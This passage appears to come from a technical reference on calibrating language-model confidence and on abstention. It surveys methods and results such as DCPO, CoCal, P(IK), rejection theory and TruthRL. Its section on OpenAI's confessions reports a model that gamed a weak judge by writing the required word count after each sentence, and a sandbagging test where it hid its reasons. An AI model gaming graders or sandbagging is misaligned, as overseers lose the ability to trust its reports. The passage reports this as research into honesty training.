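Suppose that a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, so it has to state the same confidence after both. DCPO's target is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85 after a right answer and 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35 after a wrong one. The expected error for a stated confidence $q$ is

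$$0.7\,|q - 0.85| + 0.3\,|q - 0.35|.$$

For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the average absolute error is 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.15, the minimum, if it states 85%. Training on this reward would therefore make the model 15 points overconfident. The report that earns the best reward is $(1+r)/2$ for a success rate $r$ above one half and $r/2$ for one below, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time does best by stating 15%. Squared error would give the right result in both cases, because it is lowest at the average of the targets, which for the first model is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70.

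A model that could perfectly tell its right responses from its wrong ones should state 100% confidence in the right ones and 0% in the wrong ones, but DCPO's reward would favour 85% and 35%. Using squared error wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from mixing the group's success rate into the target.

These distortions don't simply predict the ablation results. Using only the success rate as the target should cause the least bias on a single question, but it gave the highest ECE of the three targets, 0.209. Most of this came from the AIME problems, where its ECE was 0.330 and 0.433, compared with 0.038 on MATH-500. One possible reason is that the model can't tell the exact success rate of a new problem. Predicting the median success rate of similar training problems, rather than the mean, then minimises absolute error, and if the model solves most of those problems reliably, the median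 is close to 100%.

The researchers did not test DCPO with squared error, though this would be an easy change. Li and colleagues use squared error in CoCA, but CoCA also has a different confidence target and asks for confidence before the answer, so comparing it with DCPO would not isolate the effect of the loss.

### Confessions: rewarding an honest report

OpenAI has used two rewards to train models to be honest about their own behaviour. After answering, the model writes a confession, in which it lists what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did so, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, style and safety, while the confession earns one only for honesty. Admitting to a fault, such as cheating on a test, raises the confession's reward and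 leaves the answer's reward unchanged.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a false solution. Cheating then earns more of the first reward. But a model that has cheated can point to the evidence when it confesses, and a judge can check one specific admission much more easily than a whole solution. Honesty earns more of the second reward if the judge accepts a true confession more often than a false one.

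In one experiment, the model had to write texts with a prescribed number of words in each sentence. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the prescribed number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. During training, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate and by the end were almost always right.

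Barak and colleagues also tested kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered, comparing the model's confessions before and after training. After training, the model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken when it had misbehaved. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, because the untrained model rarely accused itself falsely. Results got worse in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to avoid some consequence. In most of these cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but not to its reason for doing so.

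Confessions are less suited to the errors that "I am unsure" is meant to flag. Barak and colleagues found that the model failed to confess more often when it was confused than when it had deliberately broken an instruction. A model that treats a wrong date as correct has no basis for confessing an error. The judge also works without an answer key. This lets OpenAI use confessions in all kinds of training, but both the model and the judge can miss a factual error. Rewards like those of RLCR and DCPO penalise such errors because they compare confidence with the actual outcome.

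## Giving confidence its own parameters

Even with separate rewards, training a model's confidence can change its answers, because both depend on the same weights. A developer can prevent this by freezing the model's weights and training a separate predictor to estimate whether the model's answers are right. The predictor's input may include the question, the answer or the model's hidden states, which are its internal representations of each token.

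### A predictor and a rejector

In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri set out a theory of this arrangement for classifiers with two labels. A predictor $h$ chooses the label for an input $x$, and a rejector $r$ decides whether to give it. The system answers if $r(x)$ is positive and abstains otherwise. A wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $c$ and a right answer costs nothing, so the loss is

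$$L = \mathbf{1}[h(x) \text{ wrong}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[r(x) > 0] + c\cdot\mathbf{1}[r(x) \le 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. If the label has a chance $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average, so the best rule is to abstain whenever $p \le 1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

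A predictor that knows the true probabilities needs no separate rejector, because a cut-off on its own score gives the same rule. Cortes and colleagues give a simple example where this fails for a more limited predictor. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, and the predictor labels everything to the right of a point positive and everything to the left negative. Its confidence in each label is the input's distance from that point. If the labels at the far left are unpredictable, the system should abstain there, but a cut-off on distance would reject the inputs nearest the point first. A rejector with its own parameters can set a separate boundary and reject the inputs at the far left instead.

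They also prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples, every pair satisfies

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \mathfrak{R}_m(H) + (1+c)\,\mathfrak{R}_m(R) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The terms $\mathfrak{R}_m(H)$ and $\mathfrak{R}_m(R)$ measure how well the available predictors and rejectors could fit random labels on $m$ examples. The bound assumes that training and test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for new kinds of question. It is also of little use for networks large enough to fit random labels, because these terms are then too large for the bound to rule out any loss value. For language models, the theory is more useful for choosing a loss function than for predicting how well the trained model will work.

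### Why two stages are easier than one

The loss $L$ jumps between fixed values, so developers have to train on a smoother substitute. For two labels, Cortes and colleagues found substitutes that lead to the best predictor and rejector when both are trained together. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) showed in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* that finding such substitutes is harder with more labels.

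The natural joint loss multiplies the classification loss by a factor that shrinks as the rejector moves towards abstaining. Mao and colleagues prove that this can give the wrong rule unless the lowest achievable classification loss depends only on the probability of the most likely label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition. For example, one input's three labels might have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another's 50%, 25% and 25%. The best guess is right half the time in both cases, so the rejector should treat them alike. But the lowest cross-entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.04 for the second, so joint training would push the rejector harder towards abstaining on the second. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) restates the condition and notes that it also excludes the multi-class exponential loss. Mao and colleagues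 found three losses that meet the condition, but all are awkward to use with neural networks.

Training in two stages avoids the problem. The developer first trains the predictor with ordinary cross-entropy, then keeps it fixed and trains the rejector on

$$\mathbf{1}[h(x) \text{ wrong}]\;\Phi(-r(x)) + c\,\Phi(r(x)), \qquad \Phi(t) = \ln(1 + e^{-t}).$$

If the fixed predictor is wrong on an input with probability $e$, this loss is lowest at $r = \ln(c/e)$, which is positive exactly when $e < c$. Labels marking the predictor's own outputs as right or wrong are therefore enough to learn when it should abstain.

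Mao and colleagues prove that the excess loss of the predictor and rejector together is bounded by the sum of two terms, one per stage, which depend on how far that stage's loss is above its minimum. The guarantee assumes that the rejector can output either "answer" or "abstain" for any input, and it includes correction terms that vanish only if the predictors and rejectors can represent any function. The guarantee doesn't show that two stages are better than one. Cortes and colleagues argue that joint training has an advantage because a predictor that can abstain on hopeless examples doesn't have to be distorted to fit them. The negative result covers only one form of joint loss, and R-Tuning and RLCR use others.

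For text, there is a more practical reason to fix the predictor first. In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023) studied a model that rewrites a sentence from an article so that it makes sense by itself. Most sentences have many good rewrites, so a program can't check the output against an answer key, and joint training would need a new human judgment whenever the model changed its output. With the model fixed, the researchers could label 2,000 of its outputs by hand and use those labels to train a second language model to accept or reject its rewrites.

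Before rejection, 11.0% of the outputs were wrong. The rejector accepted 90.6% of them, and 5.1% of those were wrong. Per 100 outputs, it withheld about six wrong ones and three right ones. The same second model trained with ordinary cross-entropy could accept only 64.4% at that error rate. The theory doesn't predict such a large gap, since both losses lead to the same rule given enough data. Each training set had only 1,500 examples, about 165 of them wrong, so the gap may be specific to small datasets. The labels also apply only to the model that produced the outputs, so a new model would need new labels.

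### P(IK): predicting success from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a predictor of this kind for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know", which is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. Its only input is the question.

The model first answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so predicting a 67% chance of "I know" minimizes the cross-entropy loss. The researchers then added a value head, a small extra output that turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into a single number. They also considered having the model write a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain on new tasks.

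Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network along with the head, so they did not fully separate confidence from answers. A developer who wants unchanged answers would have to keep the original model for answering and use the fine-tuned copy only for confidence.

The table gives results for the largest model. AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions that the model usually gets right from the rest. The last column shows results after training on the tasks in the first four rows, so school mathematics was not a training task in either column.

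| Test questions | Trained on trivia only, AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks, AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Training confidence in separate parameters keeps it from changing the answers, but doesn't ensure that confidence carries over to new tasks. The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score there was far worse than after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time.

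Kadavath and colleagues also asked whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, P(IK) averaged 46.3% for A and 40.9% for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it averaged 40.8% for A and 47.7% for B. These gaps of five to seven points suggest that P(IK) depends on what the particular model knows, but only slightly. P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer, although the training questions had come without articles.

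*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates P(IK) from 20 answers per question. It uses this estimate as a control to check that the hidden state just after an answer carries information beyond how well the model knows the question.

### CoCal: learning from the answers that training produces

CoCal (companion confidence calibration), the method that Ni and colleagues introduced, rates each response instead of the question alone. It reuses the responses that a model writes during reinforcement learning:

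1. Train the model by ordinary GRPO, with correctness as the only reward. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight responses to each of 256 mathematics problems at each of 120 steps, or 245,760 responses in all.
2. Save the hidden states from the network's last layer for each response, along with the checking program's verdict. Leave out responses that were cut off at the length limit.
3. Join the hidden state of the last token to the average over all tokens in the response. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 8,192 numbers.
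4. Train a small four-layer network to turn these numbers into a confidence between 0 and 1, using squared loss. It goes through the saved responses in the order in which the model wrote them.
5. In use, let the model answer normally and feed its hidden states to the small network.

The small network can be trained on either of two targets. The binary target is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, so the loss is the Brier score. The group target is also 0 for a wrong response, but for a right one it is the fraction of the eight responses to that question that are right.

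Binary targets stay accurate as the model improves, since a wrong response from step 5 is still wrong at step 120, but group targets become outdated because the success rate changes. Group targets also make the network underconfident. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time, so the target is 70% for right responses and 0% for wrong ones. If the network can't distinguish the two, the average target is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 0% = 49%, although the right confidence is 70%. If it can distinguish them perfectly, its confidence in the right ones should be 100%, but the target is still 70%. In the tests on mathematics, where the model was right 63.8% of the time, average confidence was 59.3% with group targets and 64.4% with binary ones.

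### Comparison with shared parameters

Ni and colleagues trained RLCR and DCPO on the same problems and tested all the methods on the five sets of mathematics problems used in the DCPO experiments. The table gives averages over the five sets, and the results for the small network are those with binary targets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO model asked to state its confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
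| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |
| Same small network, trained afterwards | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| Agreement among ten answers (self-consistency) | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |

CoCal has the same accuracy as the GRPO model, which is 5.0 points above DCPO and 9.9 above RLCR. Asking for confidence accounts for 3.6 points of each gap, because the GRPO model loses that much when asked for its own. That leaves only 1.4 points for DCPO and 6.3 for RLCR that could come from training with shared parameters. The size of the 3.6-point drop is uncertain, since about two thirds of it comes from the 2023 AMC set, where accuracy fell from 85.8% to 74.0% on just 40 problems. Avoiding the drop is still a practical benefit of CoCal, which never has to ask the model for its confidence.

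CoCal's lead in calibration over RLCR is small. RLCR had the lower ECE after 80 training steps, and on the larger Qwen3-14B the final ECE was 0.082 for CoCal and 0.090 for RLCR. CoCal has a clearer lead in AUROC, with 0.897 against RLCR's 0.857 on the 14B model. RLCR also put over 99% of its responses to the 2024 AMC problems in the lowest or highest of ten confidence groups, which would leave a user little choice of cut-off. CoCal's scores were spread over a wider range.

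### Training the predictor during or after reinforcement learning

Ni and colleagues tested whether it matters that CoCal learns from the whole course of training. They trained the same kind of small network by post-hoc calibration, using only new responses from the finished model, which answered the same questions the same number of times.

On average, CoCal had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC, but its entire AUROC lead with binary targets comes from MATH-500, where it scored 0.912 against 0.754. On the other four sets, the network trained afterwards was slightly ahead, averaging 0.902 against 0.893. With group targets, CoCal's overall lead was small, at 0.884 against 0.876. Ni and colleagues also repeated the binary comparison with eight amounts of training data, and CoCal did better on both measures in seven. All eight comparisons used the same test responses, so their results are not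 independent.

CoCal's lower ECE may be due to the model making more mistakes early in training. CoCal's network therefore trains on a larger share of wrong responses and learns to give lower confidence. The network trained afterwards gave an average confidence of 71.1%, about seven points too high. Ni and colleagues suggest this explanation, but note that the two sets of responses also differ in other ways. A useful control would train the later network on extra wrong responses from the finished model, to match CoCal's share. If its ECE then fell to CoCal's level, the early responses would have no special value for calibration on these problems.

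CoCal also doesn't require new responses, which took 14.2 hours to generate on one B200 graphics processor. Training the small network took about 15 seconds. But a developer may not need so many responses. Using only those from the first ten steps, a twelfth of the total, CoCal already had an ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.868 when tested on the model from step 40. If post-hoc calibration needs equally little data, generating it would take a little over an hour.

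### Why an earlier post-hoc classifier did badly

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a much worse result for post-hoc calibration of Qwen3-8B. On the same five benchmarks, a three-layer classifier trained after GRPO had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations so much that post-hoc methods can't repair its confidence.

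That classifier's inputs were the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, not the model's hidden states. Its target was the success rate on the question, which is the same for right and wrong responses. It ranked responses less well than the plain probability of the response, which had an AUROC of 0.749 for the same GRPO model. The small network that Ni and colleagues trained afterwards on hidden states reached 0.872. The two papers used separate training runs, and the networks differed in their targets and losses, so the inputs may not explain the whole gap. But the AUROC of 0.872 shows that the hidden states still contain plenty of information about correctness after reinforcement learning.

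*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also tested training confidence after GRPO by updating the model's own weights. Accuracy fell to 56.3%, compared with 60.8% for DCPO, and the ECE was 0.223. This stage apparently rewarded only calibration, so it had the same weakness as the failed second stage in the CoCA experiments. A predictor with its own parameters avoids that risk even if it is trained late.

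### From mathematics to factual questions

Ni and colleagues then tested the methods on five sets of factual questions, although all the training was on mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered about 31% of these questions correctly with every method. For CoCal and the network trained afterwards, the table shows the versions with group targets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.354 | 0.666 |
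| DCPO | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| CoCal | 0.104 | 0.725 |
| Same small network, trained afterwards | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| Self-consistency | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Average token probability | 0.559 | 0.717 |

These results support learning confidence during training more strongly than the mathematics results do. CoCal's AUROC was higher than the later network's by 0.074 on average, and by 0.06 to 0.07 on each of SQuAD, WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions, so the lead doesn't come from a single dataset. With binary targets, CoCal averaged 0.726 and the later network 0.667. Responses from many stages of training are more varied, which may help the network find signs of error that also apply outside mathematics.

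Self-consistency ranked the answers slightly better than CoCal but was badly overconfident. It also needs ten responses per question, which took 3.2 seconds on MATH-500, compared with 0.37 seconds for one response plus 0.2 milliseconds for CoCal's network. The average token probability takes almost no extra computation and ranked answers nearly as well as CoCal. On factual questions, CoCal's advantage over these untrained measures is better calibration.

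The group target's downward bias may explain some of that good calibration. The group version had a lower ECE than the binary version on SQuAD (0.037 against 0.074), where the binary version was too confident, but a higher ECE on WebQuestions (0.143 against 0.130), where both were underconfident. A developer should therefore compare average confidence with accuracy on a sample of the new questions before relying on the confidence scores.

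CoCal's network also has to work when the model it reads changes. When Ni and colleagues trained it on responses up to one stage of reinforcement learning and applied it to the model from another, its AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and its ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. It improved on the stated confidence of DCPO-trained models at all three stages tested, but with RLCR-trained models it clearly helped only at the first stage, perhaps because RLCR changes the hidden states more. The confidence network may therefore need retraining after the answering model is trained further.

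### Confidence before the answer

The same approach can produce a version of P(IK) without fine-tuning the answering model. Ni and colleagues trained a network to predict the success rate of the eight responses from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The network gave an estimate within 25 to 44 milliseconds, while a full response took about one to four minutes in the same unoptimised setup. A system could use the early estimate to decide, before answering, whether to search for information or pass the question to a stronger model.

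The early estimate was less accurate. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.785, compared with 0.884 for the group version that reads the response. On factual questions, it was 0.650, compared with 0.725. Part of the gap is unavoidable because an estimate made before the answer gives every response to a question the same score.

### What separate parameters cost

CoCal requires access to the model's hidden states, so companies can use it on their own models, and anyone can use it on a model with downloadable weights. Customers who receive only text from a closed model can't use it, but they could train a second model to judge the text, as Mohri and colleagues did.

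The other drawback is that CoCal doesn't change the confidence the model expresses in its own words. When asked, the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B stated 97.4% confidence on average in its mathematics answers but was right 60.2% of the time. A program therefore has to display the network's number next to the answer or use it to withhold the answer. If it displays the number, users may see a confident explanation beside a low score. A developer could train the model to state the network's number in its own words, but that would again update the weights that produce the answers.

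## Turning confidence into a decision to abstain

Whether a model should abstain depends on its confidence and on how likely an answer has to be right before it is worth giving. An even chance is good enough in a pub quiz, but 90% may be too low for the dose of a medicine. A model can learn to estimate the chance that its answer is right, but the developer or user has to choose the threshold below which it abstains.

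### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model should abstain. It should still give an answer with a 95% chance of being right, which has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Cortes and colleagues' rule for classifiers is the same, with a penalty of $c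 = 1 - t$ for abstaining.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is close to its true chance of being right. For example, the 90/40 model from the start of this reference states 90% confidence on five questions and gets four right. At $t = 0.85$, a wrong answer loses about 5.7 points, so the model would answer all five questions and score 4 − 5.7 = −1.7, while abstaining on them would have scored 0. A good AUROC doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the level of confidence, not the ranking of the answers.

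### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which corresponds to $t = 0$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests reward guessing, just as training does when it rewards only right answers. If two models know the same things, one that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements.

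Kalai and colleagues propose stating $t$ in the instructions for each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. (For $t = 0.75$ the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want this in the tests that developers already compete on, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, because they think a separate test for false statements would have little influence. If a test doesn't state the penalty, no single model is best, because the size of the penalty determines how often a model should abstain. Once the test states $t$, the best policy at every threshold is to answer only when confidence exceeds $t$. They call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

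Changing the scoring wouldn't remove the gaps in a model's knowledge. Kalai and colleagues also argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Better scoring could only encourage the model to abstain on the birthdays it doesn't know.

The argument about scores is sound, but the paper has no experiment that trains models under different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in finished models comes from these tests. Training experiments provide more direct evidence.

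### How rewarding only right answers reduces abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small models on competition mathematics, rewarding only right answers. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On UMWP, a set of word problems without an answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after. Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, a loss the researchers call the hallucination tax.

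They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by, for example, deleting a key condition or making it vague. For these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell below gives the result of training on ordinary problems, then with the 10% mixture. The accuracy column averages five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | Accuracy, answerable problems |
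|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 52.8% / 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 53.4% / 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 33.8% / 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 49.4% / 47.2% |

The three larger models learned to refuse but lost two to four points of accuracy. The smallest needed a mixture of 30%. Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge in general. However, the experiment included no factual questions with answers, so a model that refused every question outside mathematics would have scored 100% on SelfAware.

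The reward also gives models little reason to abstain on problems that are hard but answerable. If a problem has a chance $u$ of being unanswerable, and the model has a chance $p$ of solving it otherwise, the expected reward is $(1-u)p$ for answering and $u$ for refusing. When $u$ is 10%, answering has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above about 11%. The training therefore mainly teaches models to notice missing information. Some of the refusals it rewarded may have been wrong, since about 13% of the rewritten problems in a hand-checked sample were faulty.

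### TruthRL: a separate value for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule with $t = 0.5$.

Training uses GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1 and abstentions earn 0, so a group of $G$ responses with $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers has an average reward of $(R-W)/G$. An abstention is therefore above average exactly when $W$ is greater than $R$. Training makes abstention more likely on questions the model gets wrong more often than right, and less likely on questions it gets right more often than wrong. Nobody has to label the questions as known or unknown, and the signal stays current as the model improves. By contrast, a two-valued reward gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.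 If a group contains only those, all its responses earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from it.

The table gives right answers, then wrong answers, as percentages of all questions. The figures are averages over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Model | Untrained | Two-valued reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
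| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that reward, TruthRL gave 29 to 58 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 6 to 10 fewer right ones. This is far better than abstaining at random, which would have removed about as many right answers as wrong ones in the two rows with documents. For Llama with documents on CRAG, one of the four sets, TruthRL lowered wrong answers from the untrained model's 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

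TruthRL builds one threshold into the model. With documents, Llama was right about 70% of the time when it didn't abstain, which is good enough at $t = 0.5$. At $t = 0.9$, the same answers would score 44.4 − 9 × 18.8 = −125 points per 100 questions, far worse than always abstaining. A user who needs a higher threshold would have to retrain the model or filter its answers with a confidence score. Even at $t = 0.5$, both models scored slightly below zero on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets, with or without documents.

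### Rewarding doubt about unusual answers

TruthRL judges each answer against the answer key, whereas *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* bases its abstention reward on agreement among the model's answers. In its method, FiSCoRe, the model responds to each question ten times, each time giving an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". A separate language model groups answers with the same meaning. A response earns a reward for "sure" if its answer belongs to a group of at least five, and for "unsure" if the group is smaller.

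If seven responses say "Paris" and the other three each give a different answer, the model should therefore say "sure" after "Paris" and "unsure" after the rest. Semantic entropy would give all ten responses the same label. But FiSCoRe shares the main weakness of other agreement measures, since it rewards "sure" after an error that the model makes at least five times out of ten.

The model can also earn the confidence reward by giving ten different wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". When trained with only the confidence and format rewards, the model abstained on almost everything. The full method therefore also rewards right answers, as RLCR does, which requires an answer key.

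Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on ParaRel alone, and "unsure" counted as abstaining. The reliability score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a model answers questions that the original model got right with how well it abstains on those the original got wrong. A model that always answers or always abstains scores 0. Each table cell gives the score on ParaRel, then the average over TriviaQA, NQ and SciQ, which were not used in training.

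| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 / 44.2 | 82.7 / 47.1 |
| Supervised, semantic-entropy labels | 76.6 / 39.6 | 76.5 / 48.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, semantic-entropy labels | 73.9 / 57.2 | 79.0 / 62.8 |
| FiSCoRe | 74.3 / 64.8 | 76.6 / 70.8 |

R-Tuning did best on ParaRel, but its scores fell sharply on the new datasets because the models abstained far too often. Llama answered 68.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before training, 26.3% after R-Tuning and 61.7% after FiSCoRe. Switching from supervised training to reinforcement learning, with the same semantic-entropy labels, produced about two thirds of FiSCoRe's lead over the supervised version. The change of training method therefore seems to matter more for transfer than the finer reward.

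### The threshold a model already uses

Models also abstain without any such training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence threshold below which models abstain. The researchers gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions four answer options each. The models first had to choose an option, and the researchers calculated their confidence from the token probabilities, calibrated on other questions. The models then saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

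Gemma 3 27B was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 39%. That threshold is low, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The threshold was 77% for GPT-4o and 74% for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. The models shift gradually from abstaining to answering around these thresholds, so at 56% confidence Gemma would still abstain about a quarter of the time.

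To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations directly. They averaged the activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence questions, then used the difference between the averages as the direction in which to shift them. Shifting the activations towards high confidence reduced abstention to 7.0% on 500 other questions, and shifting them towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%. Without any shift, the rate was about 28%.

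The experiment shows that this internal direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents only confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to abstaining, so the direction may partly encode a readiness to abstain. Abstaining more also raised the accuracy of Gemma's answers only a little, from 53.7% when it answered 93% of the questions to 59.2% when it answered a third.

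The researchers then told the models to answer only when their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. Even with this prompt, Gemma only partly followed the threshold. When its confidence rose by ten points, the highest threshold at which it would answer rose by 6.6 points, instead of the ten expected if it had followed the instruction exactly.

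When Gemma is 80% confident, the paper puts its break-even threshold at about 53.5%, but the ideal is 80%. That figure seems to leave out the paper's adjustment for question difficulty. With it, the published coefficients give about 62% for an average question, which is still too cautious. Stating the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, therefore doesn't ensure that a model will apply it, but a program can apply it exactly by comparing it with a confidence score.

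### Training the model to abstain or adding a selector

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They scored a right answer $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, which are the threshold rule's scores multiplied by $1-t$.

In the reinforcement learning runs, the model received a question and a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90, then answered or abstained. The researchers compared four versions of this training, which differed in whether the algorithm compared four or eight responses at a time, whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold or stayed fixed at 0.75.

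The other approach left the answering model unchanged. A selector used the question and the proposed answer to estimate whether the answer was right. The researchers built it by adding a small set of weights to a copy of the same model and training those weights on 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They then calibrated the selector's scores on 500 further questions, and a program showed an answer only if the score exceeded the threshold. As an alternative that took less computation, they asked the original model whether its answer was correct and calibrated the probability of "True" in the same way.

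They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used. The test sets were 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a dataset not used in any of the training or calibration. Each cell gives the average score, the answer rate and the share of answers that were wrong.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
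|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 / 79.4% / 42.9% | −0.279 / 57.1% / 74.1% |
| Best of the four reinforcement learning versions | 0.009 / 27.6% / 22.1% | −0.023 / 10.0% / 48.5% |
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 0.024 / 20.2% / 23.0% | −0.031 / 10.7% / 63.6% |
| Selector | 0.042 / 30.9% / 14.5% | −0.012 / 9.5% / 43.0% |

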